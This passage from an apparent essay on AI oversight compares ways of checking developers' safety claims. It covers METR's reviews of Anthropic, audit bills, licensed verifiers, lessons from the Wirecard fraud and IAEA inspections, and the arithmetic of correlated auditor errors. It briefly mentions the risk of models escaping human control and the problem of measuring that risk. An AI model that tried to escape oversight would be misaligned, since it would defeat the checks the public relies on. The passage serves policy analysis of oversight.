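Other critics question how close evaluators are to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared donors and job moves among evaluators, charities and AI developers. A group of twelve research organizations has published standards for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence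 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says the standards overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage.

Ties like these are a reason for caution, but they don't show that a particular finding is wrong. METR has published conclusions that a developer might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had shared extensive private data with METR and could redact the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made any redactions.

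Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review on much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can't verify the facts behind an argument, though it can find faults in the argument itself.

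In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Closer access would help evaluators choose what to examine, but it would also give them more to lose if the company ended the arrangement. For this reason, Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

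### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 makes hiring an auditor a legal duty. Because the developer hires the auditor, it also pays the auditor.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, shows in more detail how a yearly audit might work. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials. The audit report would have had to assess the developer's steps to comply, list any violations, and evaluate its internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted copy and given the full version to the attorney general on request.

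An audit of this kind tests compliance, often with a safety framework that the developer wrote. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires an engineer to calculate the training compute and a manager to approve the result. The auditor finds the calculation and the manager's signature, and correctly reports that Larkfield followed its framework. But the engineer used the wrong chip speed and left out the reinforcement learning. To find these errors, the auditor would have to check the figure against evidence from outside the calculation. Election officials check both compliance and accuracy. They first use a compliance audit to establish that the paper ballots are trustworthy, and then use the ballots to check the count.

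Many claims about safety are harder to audit than a compute figure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran a certain test without knowing whether a good score means the model is safe.

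An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who hires the auditor matters a lot. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it's hard to say which one helped most. Illinois could try the same approach by charging AI developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

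### Licensed verification organizations

Some proposals would have the government license the organizations that check AI developers. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results developers had to achieve, such as keeping a certain risk below a set level. Private organizations would design the tests and compete for developers' business, and every developer would have to hire one. The government would monitor these organizations and revoke the license of any that was too lenient.

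California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. The attorney general would have designated the organizations, and developers they certified would have gained some protection in lawsuits.

Licensing could bring in more technical expertise than a government can easily hire. It would also give licensed examiners a reason to protect their reputation for strictness, since they could lose their whole business. But developers would still choose and pay their own examiners, and might look for the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The threat of losing a license works only if the government can tell when an examiner has been too lenient, so the government would need to repeat some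 tests itself.

### Asking the bank directly

To check a company's claim about its cash, a financial auditor writes to the bank to ask for the balance, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. This is called direct confirmation. The auditor has to control both steps, including finding the bank's address independently, because otherwise the company could forge the reply.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when auditors don't confirm a company's claims directly with outside parties. Wirecard said it had €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that the documents showing this were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The company filed for insolvency within days. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY had gone at least three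 years without asking a bank in Singapore to confirm up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to have there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee who supposedly managed the accounts.

EY failed at Wirecard despite having plenty of the company's records, because those records came from the people it was supposed to be checking. The investigators at OpenAI faced the same risk, since they couldn't retrieve the data themselves.

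Auditors could confirm some claims in AI developers' reports directly with outside parties. Larkfield's auditor could ask a cloud company how many chip-hours it had billed to Larkfield, or ask a publisher whether it had licensed its news archive to Larkfield. If Larkfield reported breaking into another company's systems, the auditor could ask the victim what its records showed. This method works less well for omissions, because the auditor wouldn't know to ask a second cloud company that Larkfield had never mentioned.

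### How nuclear inspectors combine evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons. It uses what the country declares, what inspectors find through visits, cameras and samples, and what it learns from other sources, such as satellite images, trade data and other governments.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site. Part of the plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over a longer period. American satellite images also suggested two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine them, so the IAEA could show that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium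 the country had.

An AI regulator could combine its evidence in a similar way, using a developer's report, inspections of its data centers, and records from chip sellers and electricity companies. However, computing leaves nothing like americium behind, so a chip that trained a secret model last year looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Unlike nuclear material, which is scarce, a stolen or hidden model can also be copied like any other file. Inspectors who weigh plutonium know what they are measuring, but people still disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

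The IAEA also has rights under agreements that countries have signed, while the investigators at OpenAI were there by invitation. Bak-Coleman notes that the proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies borrows from another nuclear practice, stationing resident inspectors at American power plants. Those inspectors work for a federal regulator, and a plant's owner can't remove them for findings it dislikes.

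### Who checks the auditor?

Auditors make mistakes, and some are dishonest. A regulator can inspect their work but may also be wrong. When the Financial Times reported suspected fraud at Wirecard in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists.

Adding another auditor helps only to the extent that the new one wouldn't make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a false compute figure. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two auditors both miss it is 4%. But if half of that 20% comes from cases where the developer has forged the records so well that nobody relying on them would notice, two auditors who rely on those records will both miss the false figure at least 10% of the time.

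| Number of auditors | Chance that all miss it, if independent | Chance that all miss it, if they rely on the same records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

If the auditors all relied on the same records, even a hundred of them would leave a 10% chance that the falsehood survived. Adding an engineer who saw the training run would help more than adding a third auditor. If the engineer had a 50% chance of speaking up regardless of what was in the records, adding the engineer to two auditors would cut the chance that nobody exposed the figure from 11% to about 6%.

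It also helps if the sources have different interests. An auditor may want to keep a client, while a short seller, who profits when a company's shares fall, wants to find fraud and may exaggerate it. A whistleblower may be angry with a manager, and an electricity company may not care what the meter shows as long as the customer pays. At Wirecard, short sellers, journalists and a company lawyer all raised concerns before the auditor refused to approve the accounts. None of them had to be completely trustworthy, because the banks could confirm whether the money existed.

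Extra sources also produce more false alarms. If three independent sources each wrongly dispute 5% of accurate reports, at least one source will dispute about 14% of accurate reports, and someone will have to investigate each case.
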